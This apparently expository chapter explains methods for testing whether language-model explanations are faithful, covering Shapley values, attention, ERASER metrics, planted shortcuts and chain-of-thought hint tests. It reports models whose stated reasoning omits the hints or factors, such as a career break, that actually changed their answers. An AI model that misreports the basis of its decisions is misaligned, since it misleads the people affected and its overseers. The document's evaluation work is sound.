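Each word in "not good" can be kept or removed, so the text has only four possible copies. Suppose the model gives a 0.5 probability of "positive" for the empty text, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.9 for "good" alone and 0.1 for both. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 0.675, subtracts 0.45 if "not" is present and adds 0.05 if "good" is present. It gives 0.275 for the full text, where the model gives 0.1, and it is also wrong by 0.175 on each of the other three copies. Better fitting can't remove this error, because the formula adds a fixed effect for each word, while in the model the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

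### Shapley values for two words

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that uses them to score a model's inputs. A word's score is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

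| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | 0.05 |

The two scores add up to −0.40, the difference between the model's output for the full text (0.1) and for no text (0.5). *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) calls this property local accuracy. It explains that among methods that add up a separate score for each input, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with missingness and consistency. Missingness means an absent word scores zero. Consistency means a word's score can't fall if the model changes in a way that makes the word contribute more.

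These are sensible properties, but a score of 0.05 for "good" is misleading because it suggests that the word hardly mattered. If the two words had acted separately, "not" would have lowered the probability by 0.1 and "good" would have raised it by 0.4, giving 0.8. The actual probability is 0.1, so their interaction accounts for the remaining −0.7. The Shapley calculation splits this equally between the two words, and the −0.35 assigned to "good" almost cancels the 0.4 that the word adds by itself.

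Occlusion gave "good" a score of −0.3, while the word's Shapley value is slightly positive. Both numbers are correct, because occlusion measures how the model's output changes when the word is removed from this text, whereas the Shapley value averages the word's effect over artificial, shorter versions of the text. If an employer reports only that "this word scored −0.3", the reader can't tell which measure it used.

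Sun describes highlights that score pairs of words or phrases, and these could show the −0.7 separately. But a 300-word CV contains 44,850 pairs of words, so someone would have to decide which few to show.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical for long texts, because the number of word combinations doubles with each extra word. Twenty words have about a million combinations and 300 words have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's fitting method and assumes that inputs are independent and that the model is linear, although words in ordinary text depend on each other and language models are not linear.

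### The dispute over attention

Many language models contain attention mechanisms, which mix information from different tokens. An attention weight is one token's share of the mix, and the weights in each mix add up to 1. Because models already compute these weights, researchers began to display them as highlights.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, gave two reasons not to treat attention weights as explanations. They found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient scores. They also found that replacing a trained model's attention weights with very different ones, while changing nothing else, could leave its output almost the same. If a model calls a review positive whether the weight falls on "brilliant" or on "by", a map showing the weight on "brilliant" doesn't establish why the model called it positive.

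Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swap. A model computes its attention weights with components that were trained together with the rest of it, so weights that an experimenter chooses separately for each text don't belong to any real model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the swap was too easy. The model reduces a review, which averages 179 tokens in one of the datasets, to a single number that many different sets of weights could produce. In their view, attention offers *an* explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false.

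Their own experiments gave mixed results. They first forced models to give every word equal weight. On two news-sorting tasks, performance hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, where 1 is perfect), so attention could not explain much about those models. On a task of finding diabetes in hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave attention weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original model, which suggests that the original weights picked out informative words.

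Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete new models to copy the original outputs while attending to different words. This fairer version of the swap succeeded to some extent on all four remaining tasks. The simple model usually did poorly when guided by the copies' weights, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes task, but on a task about anaemia it did as well as with the original weights.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that models can reach the same outputs with different attention weights, so an attention map is not the single correct account of a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that the weights aren't arbitrary, at least on some tasks. The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. A rejected applicant wants the reason that actually led to the decision, so an attention map is not enough for her unless a further test supports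 it. Both papers' conclusions come from small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models.

Later work mostly supports this cautious reading. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found in a deletion test that attention weights combined with their gradients identified important words better than the weights alone. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model instructed not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The paper treats attention as a sign of where information goes, not necessarily of what the model does with it.

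Some developers still use attention to choose which text to highlight, then test the highlights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences of a legal case that get the most attention from the model, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes.

Highlights can also be designed to mislead. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) describes research showing that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender. An employer should therefore run its own tests on a vendor's highlights, especially if the vendor offers them as evidence that the system is fair.

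### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, have become the standard way to test highlights. In both, *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original output:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

Suppose the invented screener gives the payroll applicant's CV a 0.90 probability of "reject". The probability falls to 0.35 when the employer deletes the highlighted words, which include "career break", so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. When the screener sees only the highlighted words, the probability is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, which means the output depended on those words, and low sufficiency, which means the words were nearly enough to produce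 the output on their own.

The measures can legitimately disagree. If either of two faults in a CV would lead to rejection, highlighting only one gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the other fault still causes a rejection when the highlighted one is removed.

Most methods score every word, so a tester must decide how many of the top words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words people had marked in each dataset. They also calculated both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results, which makes the final scores less dependent on one cut-off.

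*ERASER* contains seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for the right answer, so it can also measure plausibility. On one of them, which asks what a medical trial found, attention agreed with the human markings far better than gradients or LIME did (0.506 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.016 and 0.014). But deleting the words that attention highlighted made essentially no difference to the model's output (comprehensiveness was −0.002). The model was poor at the task, which may partly explain this, but anyone judging the highlights by eye would have chosen the wrong method.

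### Scoring random highlights too

Whether a comprehensiveness of 0.55 is high depends on what happens when the same number of random words are deleted. If random deletions from the invented CV lower the probability of "reject" only to 0.85, the highlights mark important words. If random deletions lower it to 0.38, the screener is sensitive to the loss of almost any words, and the highlights add very little information.

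A comprehensiveness score of about 0.2 was a good result in one published test and no better than chance in another. DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME averaged 0.212 on a fact-checking dataset, compared with 0.034 for a random ranking and only 0.037 for attention. But *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports that random highlights scored 0.202 on short film reviews.

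Sufficiency also needs a comparison. Most past applicants in the invented example were rejected, so the screener might give an empty CV a 0.80 probability of "reject". In that case, the highlighted words alone would not have raised the probability, despite a sufficiency of 0.10.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) includes both comparisons in its test. The test keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the original output remains, counting the output for an empty text as zero. It then does the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the highlights beat. If the screener's highlights beat 46 of 50, the win rate is 92%. Highlights no better than random selections should average about 50%.

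### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which the researchers seldom state.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must then be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this logic when they trained their copies. The assumption is doubtful as a general rule, since one program can multiply with a stored table and another by repeated addition, and both give the same answers.

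The prediction assumption applies the same idea to a single model. Under this assumption, the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too. The screener could violate this assumption by rejecting one of two nearly identical CVs for a career break and the other for a missing certificate.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness and methods that give each word its own score both depend on it. The phrase "not good" violates it, as does a CV in which a gap matters only because the application is for a senior post. Jacovi and Goldberg say they don't necessarily endorse this assumption.

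Because of these weaknesses, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. One clear contradiction can show that a method is unreliable on a certain kind of text, but passing on a few hundred texts doesn't prove that the method will work on the next one.

### The trouble with deleting words

A model learns from complete texts, but deleting words to test a highlight can leave fragments. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous seductive" when only two highlighted words remain. If the output changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to text unlike its training data. Deleting "career break" from the invented CV leaves "2024–2026:" followed by nothing, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 might partly be a reaction to the blank entry.

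Retraining the model on texts with missing words would make it familiar with such texts, but would also produce a different model. The F-Fidelity method uses a lighter form of retraining, giving the model some extra training on these texts. Basu and Chakraborty object that this shows whether highlights would be faithful if the model understood texts with missing words, while an auditor needs to know whether they are faithful to the model in use.

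Another repair is to replace the words instead of deleting them. Basu and Chakraborty fill the gaps with words from other texts, excluding words that give away the answer. The text keeps its length, though it may still make little sense and the new words may add clues. The choice of filler can determine the result. For GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, attention highlights on short film reviews had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with an unknown-word marker in the gaps.

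Yin and colleagues test highlighted words without deleting any. In their sensitivity test, they add small amounts of carefully chosen noise to the embeddings of the highlighted words and measure how much noise is needed to change the output. If the highlights are faithful, a little noise should be enough. In their stability test, they replace words with synonyms and check whether the ranking of words stays similar when the output stays similar.

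The methods rank differently on these tests. On short film reviews, occlusion had better comprehensiveness than the length of the gradient (0.498 compared with 0.371), but the gradient did better on sensitivity (0.546 compared with 0.655, where lower is better). A new method proposed by Yin and colleagues came first on both sensitivity and stability, though its sensitivity result is less impressive because the method and the test use the same technique for finding harmful noise.

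A more drastic solution is to build a system in two parts, where the first selects some of the text and the second makes the prediction from that selection alone. The second part is trained on excerpts, so they are normal input for it. DeYoung and colleagues consider such highlights faithful by construction. On film reviews, one such system scored 0.860, compared with 0.970 for a model given the full text. On fact-checking, it scored slightly higher than the full-text model (0.877 compared with 0.870). The models also differed in other ways.

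Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting claims of built-in interpretability without testing them. In a two-part screener, the first part could make the decision and then select words that signal it to the second. An applicant would know which words the second part received, but not why the first part selected them.

### Planting a shortcut

In all these tests, nobody knows which words really mattered. Bastings and colleagues solved this problem by making a model whose most important words they knew in advance.

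They took ordinary datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added 20% more examples containing invented tokens. In the simplest version, one token always meant "positive" and another always meant "negative", regardless of the review's content. In one harder version, a token affected the label only if a second token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label. They trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.

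On new texts containing the planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The models trained on the mixed data had therefore learned the planted rule, and the planted tokens must have determined their answers. A faithful method should rank these tokens at the top, and precision is the share of top places that they fill.

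The results depended heavily on details that a vendor might never mention:

- For BERT, the length of the gradient had a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across nine combinations of dataset and rule. Averaging the same gradient's numbers gave only 0.34 to 0.46, perhaps because positive and negative numbers cancel out.
- For an older recurrent network, the length of the gradient had a precision of about 0.5 on six of the nine combinations.
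- Multiplying gradient by embedding found every single-token shortcut in the older network, but precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the rule needed two tokens.
- In long reviews, integrated gradients put BERT's planted token first 59% of the time with zeros as the blank text, 99% with the token for a hidden word and 28% with the token that fills unused space.
- LIME's precision for BERT on one dataset rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000. Using 3,000 helped little more.

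This is the most convincing kind of test because the right answer is known and doesn't depend on human opinion. However, Bastings and colleagues ran each set-up once, on English texts with two possible labels, and an invented token that always predicts the label is probably easier to find than a faint preference for certain hobbies. A method that fails this test should not be used to look for subtler shortcuts, but one that passes may still miss them.

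The hypothetical employer could ask its vendor to plant a made-up word in some training CVs, label all of those CVs "invite", and train a copy of the screener on the altered data. If the highlights for the copy don't mark the word, the employer should choose another method before reading highlights for the real screener. A company that uses a large model over the internet usually can't run this test because it can't retrain the model.

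### Evidence from newer models

Basu and Chakraborty applied their test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. These models are small by current standards but much larger than BERT. The researchers tried attention and gradient highlights on four English tasks, which makes 56 combinations of model, highlighting method and task. With deletion, 18 combinations had a win rate below 50%, so random words did better than the highlights.

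That finding is a little less alarming because nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, including 49.4% and 49.6%, and these are hard to distinguish from chance. The other nine were lower, down to 29.5%. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18 and often marked words like "a" at the start of a sentence but not "gorgeous". Even at a win rate of 50%, the highlights a user sees would be no better than random ones.

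The results also depended on how words were removed. On sentence-pair inference, attention highlights for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, had a win rate of 86.4% when words were deleted but 42.6% when they were replaced. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two methods as strong evidence and a large gap as a measure of how uncertain the result is. That is reasonable, although the two tests can agree even if both are flawed.

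They also compared the highlights with the words people had marked on the same task. For three models, the amount of overlap had no detectable correlation with faithfulness (less than 0.04 in either direction). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation but probably not a strong one. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human approval can't measure faithfulness.

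No method has emerged as the best. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven *ERASER* datasets, but attention beat gradients for all seven of Basu and Chakraborty's models on short film reviews when tested by deletion. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and measures differ, but a buyer can't use either to choose a method for a new system. Chrysostomou (2022), in *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, reports that the best method varies between models, tasks and even texts in the same dataset. Lyu and colleagues add that each study typically uses only one test of faithfulness, which makes the findings hard to combine.

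The type of highlight may be part of the answer. In 2025, Sun and colleagues published a framework for comparing scores for single words with scores for pairs of words and pairs of phrases. In 2026, they published another for highlights that show how a model uses the context it receives. Sun concludes that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for every task. Basu and Chakraborty point out that the 2025 comparison used fixed ways of altering the text, so other ways might have produced different results.

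### What a tester should record

Since each of these choices can change the result, someone who reports that highlights are faithful should record all of them:

- The model version, its settings and the exact prompt. GPT-2's attention highlights had a win rate of 72.7% on short film reviews with one prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one.
- The output that the highlights explain. For the screener this would be the probability of "reject".
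- The highlighting method and its settings, such as how it reduces a gradient to one score, what it treats as blank text, or how many altered copies it uses.
- Whether it scores tokens, words or phrases, and how many it highlights. On German texts, GPT-2's attention highlights had a win rate of 47.2% when they covered a tenth of the tokens and 66.6% when they covered half.
- What happened to the other words. Basu and Chakraborty recommend at least two ways of removing them.
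- The number of random highlights used for comparison, their length and their scores.
- The texts in the test, including some that the system got wrong. Chrysostomou found a problem with popular measures of faithfulness on texts from a different field than the training data, so a test on payroll CVs may not apply to nursing CVs.
- The spread of results as well as the average.

The spread across CVs matters most to the applicant, because highlights that beat random words on 90% of CVs could still be wrong about hers. The employer should therefore test the highlights on her own CV before writing to her. It should then replace the line about the career break with several normal-looking entries, one at a time, and check whether the recommendation changes each time.

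## Testing the reasons a model gives in its own words

Highlights can show a rejected applicant which words counted against her, but a sentence would be easier to read. The hypothetical screener already writes one: "The applicant does not show recent experience with payroll software." The employer's tests traced the rejection to her career break, so this sentence is at best a euphemism for the real reason. Researchers have several tests that can detect such explanations, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

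### Before the answer and after it

A language model computes each token from the text so far, so a written reason can help cause the answer only if it comes before the answer, as in a chain of thought. A reason that the screener writes after "reject" is too late to affect that word. When the screener writes a chain of thought first, it computes "reject" from the job advert, the CV and the steps together.

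Neither kind of text has to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. A reason written after the answer only has to be a likely continuation of the text, and the model has learned from many plausible reasons that people have written. With a chain of thought, the model can still take its answer directly from the CV, regardless of the steps it wrote.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. It must contain enough information to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing its steps must change the answer. The screener's chain of thought includes the steps that the applicant's last payroll job ended in 2024 and that her skills may be out of date. Those steps are enough to lead to "reject", but they fail the second requirement if the words "career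 break" also made the screener more likely to give that answer.

### Adding something and looking for it in the explanation

In 2023 Atanasova and colleagues tested explanations by inserting words that change a model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions them. The employer could add "part-time" before "payroll administrator" on an invented CV. If the output changes from "invite" to "reject" and the explanation mentions only a missing certificate, it has left out the word that changed the output. An explanation that repeated the whole CV would pass, so the test is better at detecting bad explanations than at confirming good ones.

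The hint test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in the same year, applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. A tester records the model's answer, then asks the question again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its explanation mentions the hint. The test works on chains of thought and on reasons written after the answer.

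Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions, and the hint makes the model switch to the hinted option on 300 of them. If the explanations for 90 of those 300 answers mention the hint, the model discloses its use of the hint 30% of the time. The tester leaves out the other 700 questions because there is no sign that the hint changed those answers.

In 210 of the 300 cases, someone who read the explanation would not have learned that the hint changed the answer. The explanation mentioned the hint in the other 90 cases, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 35%. This rate covers only cases with planted hints, so it doesn't measure how often the model's explanations are faithful in ordinary use. An explanation that mentions the hint may still be wrong in other ways, and omitting the hint is not evidence that the model was trying to hide it.

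Some of the 300 answers might have changed without the hint, because many models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. The tester can estimate how many by asking every question twice without a hint and counting how often the answer moves to the option the hint would have named. If that happens 30 times, the hint probably caused 270 of the 300 changes. If all 90 admissions are among those 270, the corrected rate is 90 ÷ 270, or 33%.

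### Hint-test results for recent models

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and describes a similar test on 12 open-weight models, the newest of which came out between late 2025 and early 2026.

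Young tested 12 models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint rather than just mentioning it, and found that 69.7% did. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave 82.6%. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

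| Model | Admits using the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admits using the hint, according to keywords and panel | Hint keywords in the chain of thought | Hint keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
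| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The choice of judge affects the ranking as well as the rates. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when keywords and a panel were used to judge the answers, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was used. For hints that cited a professor, the two methods gave admission rates of 97.3% and 53.9%, probably because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, however brief. A vendor who quotes an admission rate should therefore say what counted as an admission.

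Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 test and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. He also compared each hinted answer with only one unhinted answer and did not correct for answers that would have changed anyway. He chose settings that reduce random variation, so the resulting error is probably small, but nobody has measured it.

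How often models admitted relying on a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They admitted relying on an answer key obtained through unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, but on a supposed earlier answer of their own in only 35.5%. The number of parameters a model used for each token poorly predicted how often it admitted relying on hints.

The largest difference was between the chain of thought and the final answer. Averaged over the 12 models, about 87.5% of chains of thought contained words from the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, which goes further than the evidence, since a final answer is often short and may leave out most of the reasoning. Still, an employer that shows applicants only the final answer would be giving them the text less likely to mention what influenced the decision.

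Young's study includes no closed models and none released after early 2026, so a buyer can't use it to judge how the strongest current models would do.

### Changing the chain of thought

Hint tests change the question. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead, to see whether the answer depends on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four versions:

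- **Early answering** cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer immediately.
- **Adding a mistake** puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the first part without changing its meaning and lets the model continue.
- **Filler** replaces the whole chain of thought with meaningless symbols, such as dots.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change in every version except paraphrasing, where it should stay the same. Checking only whether the answer changes misses smaller effects, so Sun and colleagues measure how far its probability falls:

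score = probability of the original answer with the full reasoning − its probability with the altered reasoning

Suppose the invented screener gives "reject" a probability of 0.90 after its full chain of thought. If the employer removes the step about outdated skills and the probability falls to 0.55, the score is 0.35. If it falls only to 0.89, that step had little effect on the decision. The employer could also change "her last payroll job ended in 2024" to "ended in 2026" and see whether the screener then recommends an interview.

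If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the planted mistake and corrected it. The question may also be so easy that the model can answer without writing any steps, even though the steps describe a sound route to the answer. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because a model that has rarely seen a row of dots in place of reasoning may be reacting to the strange text. Deleting words to test highlighted explanations causes the same problem.

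These tests also can't detect what the reasoning leaves out. If the career break led the screener to write about outdated skills, and that step then led to "reject", the chain of thought would pass the tests without mentioning the break.

### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP test needs no changes to the reasoning. It uses Shapley values, the averaged word scores described earlier for highlights, to measure how much each input word contributed to the answer. It then does the same for the explanation and compares the two sets of scores:

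CC-SHAP = (answer scores · explanation scores) ÷ (length of answer scores × length of explanation scores)

As with gradients, the dot means multiplying and adding, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squares. A result of 1 means that the input words contributed to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, and −1 means that they contributed in the same proportions but with opposite signs.

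Suppose three parts of the invented CV, "career break", "payroll" and "2024", contributed 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 to the explanation. Multiplying each part's two contributions and adding the results gives 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.16. Each set of contributions has length √0.41, so the cosine similarity is 0.16 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.39. This low agreement would be a reason to doubt the sentence about payroll software.

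But a euphemism could pass this test. If the words "career break" make the screener write "does not show recent experience", they contribute heavily to both the answer and the explanation, so the score is high even though the applicant never learns that the break mattered. CC-SHAP compares how the input words contributed to the answer and to the explanation, but it doesn't check what a reader would learn from the explanation. It is also slow, and Sun and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use in training.

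### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

Tutek and colleagues published a test in 2025 that changes the model itself. A tester splits the chain of thought into steps and briefly trains the model to unlearn the knowledge in one step at a time. The tester then asks the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the original answer probably depended on that knowledge.

Under the original rule, a chain of thought counts as faithful if erasing at least one of its steps changes the answer. This is lenient, since a chain could pass even if nine of its ten steps were irrelevant. Sun and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of steps whose erasure changes the answer. If only one of the screener's four steps does so, the score is 0.25.

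This test provides more direct evidence about the model than rewriting its text does, but it requires access to the weights. It also works only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which excludes cases where the reasoning changed the answer. Sun and colleagues point out that it can examine only knowledge stated in the chain of thought, so it can't reveal a reason the model left out. They also consider it unreliable for mathematics and code, because making a model unlearn a number or an operator may damage unrelated answers.

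Erasing stored knowledge would be of limited use on the screener, because the date of the applicant's last job is on her CV and not stored in the model. A tester could instead try to erase a general belief, such as that skills go out of date after two years.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argued that most of these tests, including their own CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model is self-consistent if its explanation fits its other behaviour, which they considered necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A tester who changes a hint or a step and observes the output learns whether the model's answers and explanations fit together, but doesn't see the computation that connects them.

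In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal features in five models that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. The overlap was fairly high, which is a form of self-consistency. They then removed the shared features and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median fall, compared with the 50% expected if overlap and the size of the fall were unrelated. High overlap therefore barely helped predict whether the shared features mattered in a particular case. Some features that did matter had no counterpart in the words of the chain of thought.

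The criticism applies more to passed tests than to failed ones, because an explanation that doesn't fit the model's behaviour can't be a complete account of it. An employer that finds the screener's explanations leave out career breaks can stop sending those explanations to applicants without first understanding the screener's internal features.

### Whether a missing hint makes an explanation false

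Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test for a different reason. A model's computation involves many factors, and a short text has to leave some out. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint might therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

The usual result appeared again in three small models. When a hint changed an answer, the chain of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Other tests on the same chains of thought showed that the reasoning often affected the answer even when it didn't mention the hint. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many set-ups, and in 60% in one of them. On Llama 3.2 3B, erasing the knowledge behind a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be used.

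Their next experiment is less convincing. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. On questions containing the professor's hint, the chance with 16 attempts was almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with more attempts as evidence that the model often uses the hint without having room to mention it. But a model that mentions the hint at random in 10% of attempts would mention it at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81).

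They reply that random mentions would increase similarly for every kind of hint, but the rates for two subtler kinds hardly rose. Different starting rates could also explain this. If a model mentions a hint in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance that it mentions the hint at least once in 16 attempts is only 1.6%. In any case, an applicant receives only one explanation.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect an answer. The direct effect is the change in the answer's probability when they add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when they leave out the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If inserting only the new reasoning raises it to 0.45, the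 indirect effect is 0.35.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought did not mention the hint. The hint changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer, so those chains of thought were not just added after the model had made its decision.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought merely because it fails a hint test, but it doesn't help the applicant much. If her career break led the screener to write about outdated skills, and those words then led to "reject", the reasoning did help cause the rejection. She still wouldn't know about the break, which she needs to know to object. A letter that left it out would also be hard to reconcile with the duty under EU privacy law to describe the procedure "actually applied". An explanation that omits the deciding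 factor is inadequate for her purposes, whether a researcher calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

### What happens when the tests disagree

If all these tests measured the same quality, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this by training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to do better on one test at a time. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with the chosen test, and trained the model to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst.

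Training on one of Lanham's four tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, which is more than the half expected by chance but far from reliable. Some tests may conflict. After training on added mistakes, paraphrasing scores got worse in 8 of 12 cases, probably because the paraphrasing test gives a higher score when the answer stays the same after the reasoning is reworded, while the added-mistakes test gives a higher score when the answer changes.

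Training on the knowledge-erasing test gave more consistent results, improving scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore consider it the better target for training. However, the improvements were small, which the count doesn't show. Across all the tests, they averaged 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the training method, and most of the scores can range from −1 to 1.

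Jia and colleagues found that two measures ranked the same pair of models in opposite orders. On difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer, four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. But when the researchers prevented each model from using its chain of thought while it answered, Qwen3-8B's answers changed less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's, which suggests that they depended less on the reasoning. Jia and colleagues conclude that the second measure is biased, but they treat the hint test as the standard, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute. Qwen3-8B may be both better at mentioning hints and less dependent on its reasoning.

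In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors against existing labels of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. On five datasets of reasoning from a Qwen3 model, early answering had an average balanced accuracy of 0.61, and a language model that read the reasoning had 0.58, where guessing would score 0.50. The labels may contain errors, but these results are too weak to justify relying on either detector to judge one applicant's explanation.

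A tester should report what each test measured, such as "mentions the hint in 30% of changed answers", and not combine the results into a single faithfulness score.

### Steps that look important

Readers of a chain of thought usually look for the step that decided the answer. In the screener's reasoning, that step appears to be "her skills may be out of date". *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can identify such steps from the text.

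They stopped a model after each step, let it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change that it makes:

importance = share of continuations that reach the same answer after the step − share that do so before it

If 44 of 50 continuations starting just before the screener's step about outdated skills end in "reject", the decision was almost settled before the step appeared. If 45 of 50 end in "reject" when they start just after the step, its importance is 0.02.

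While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote two similar remarks that it might have made an error. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In their main set of mathematics solutions, fewer than 2% of steps were consequential.

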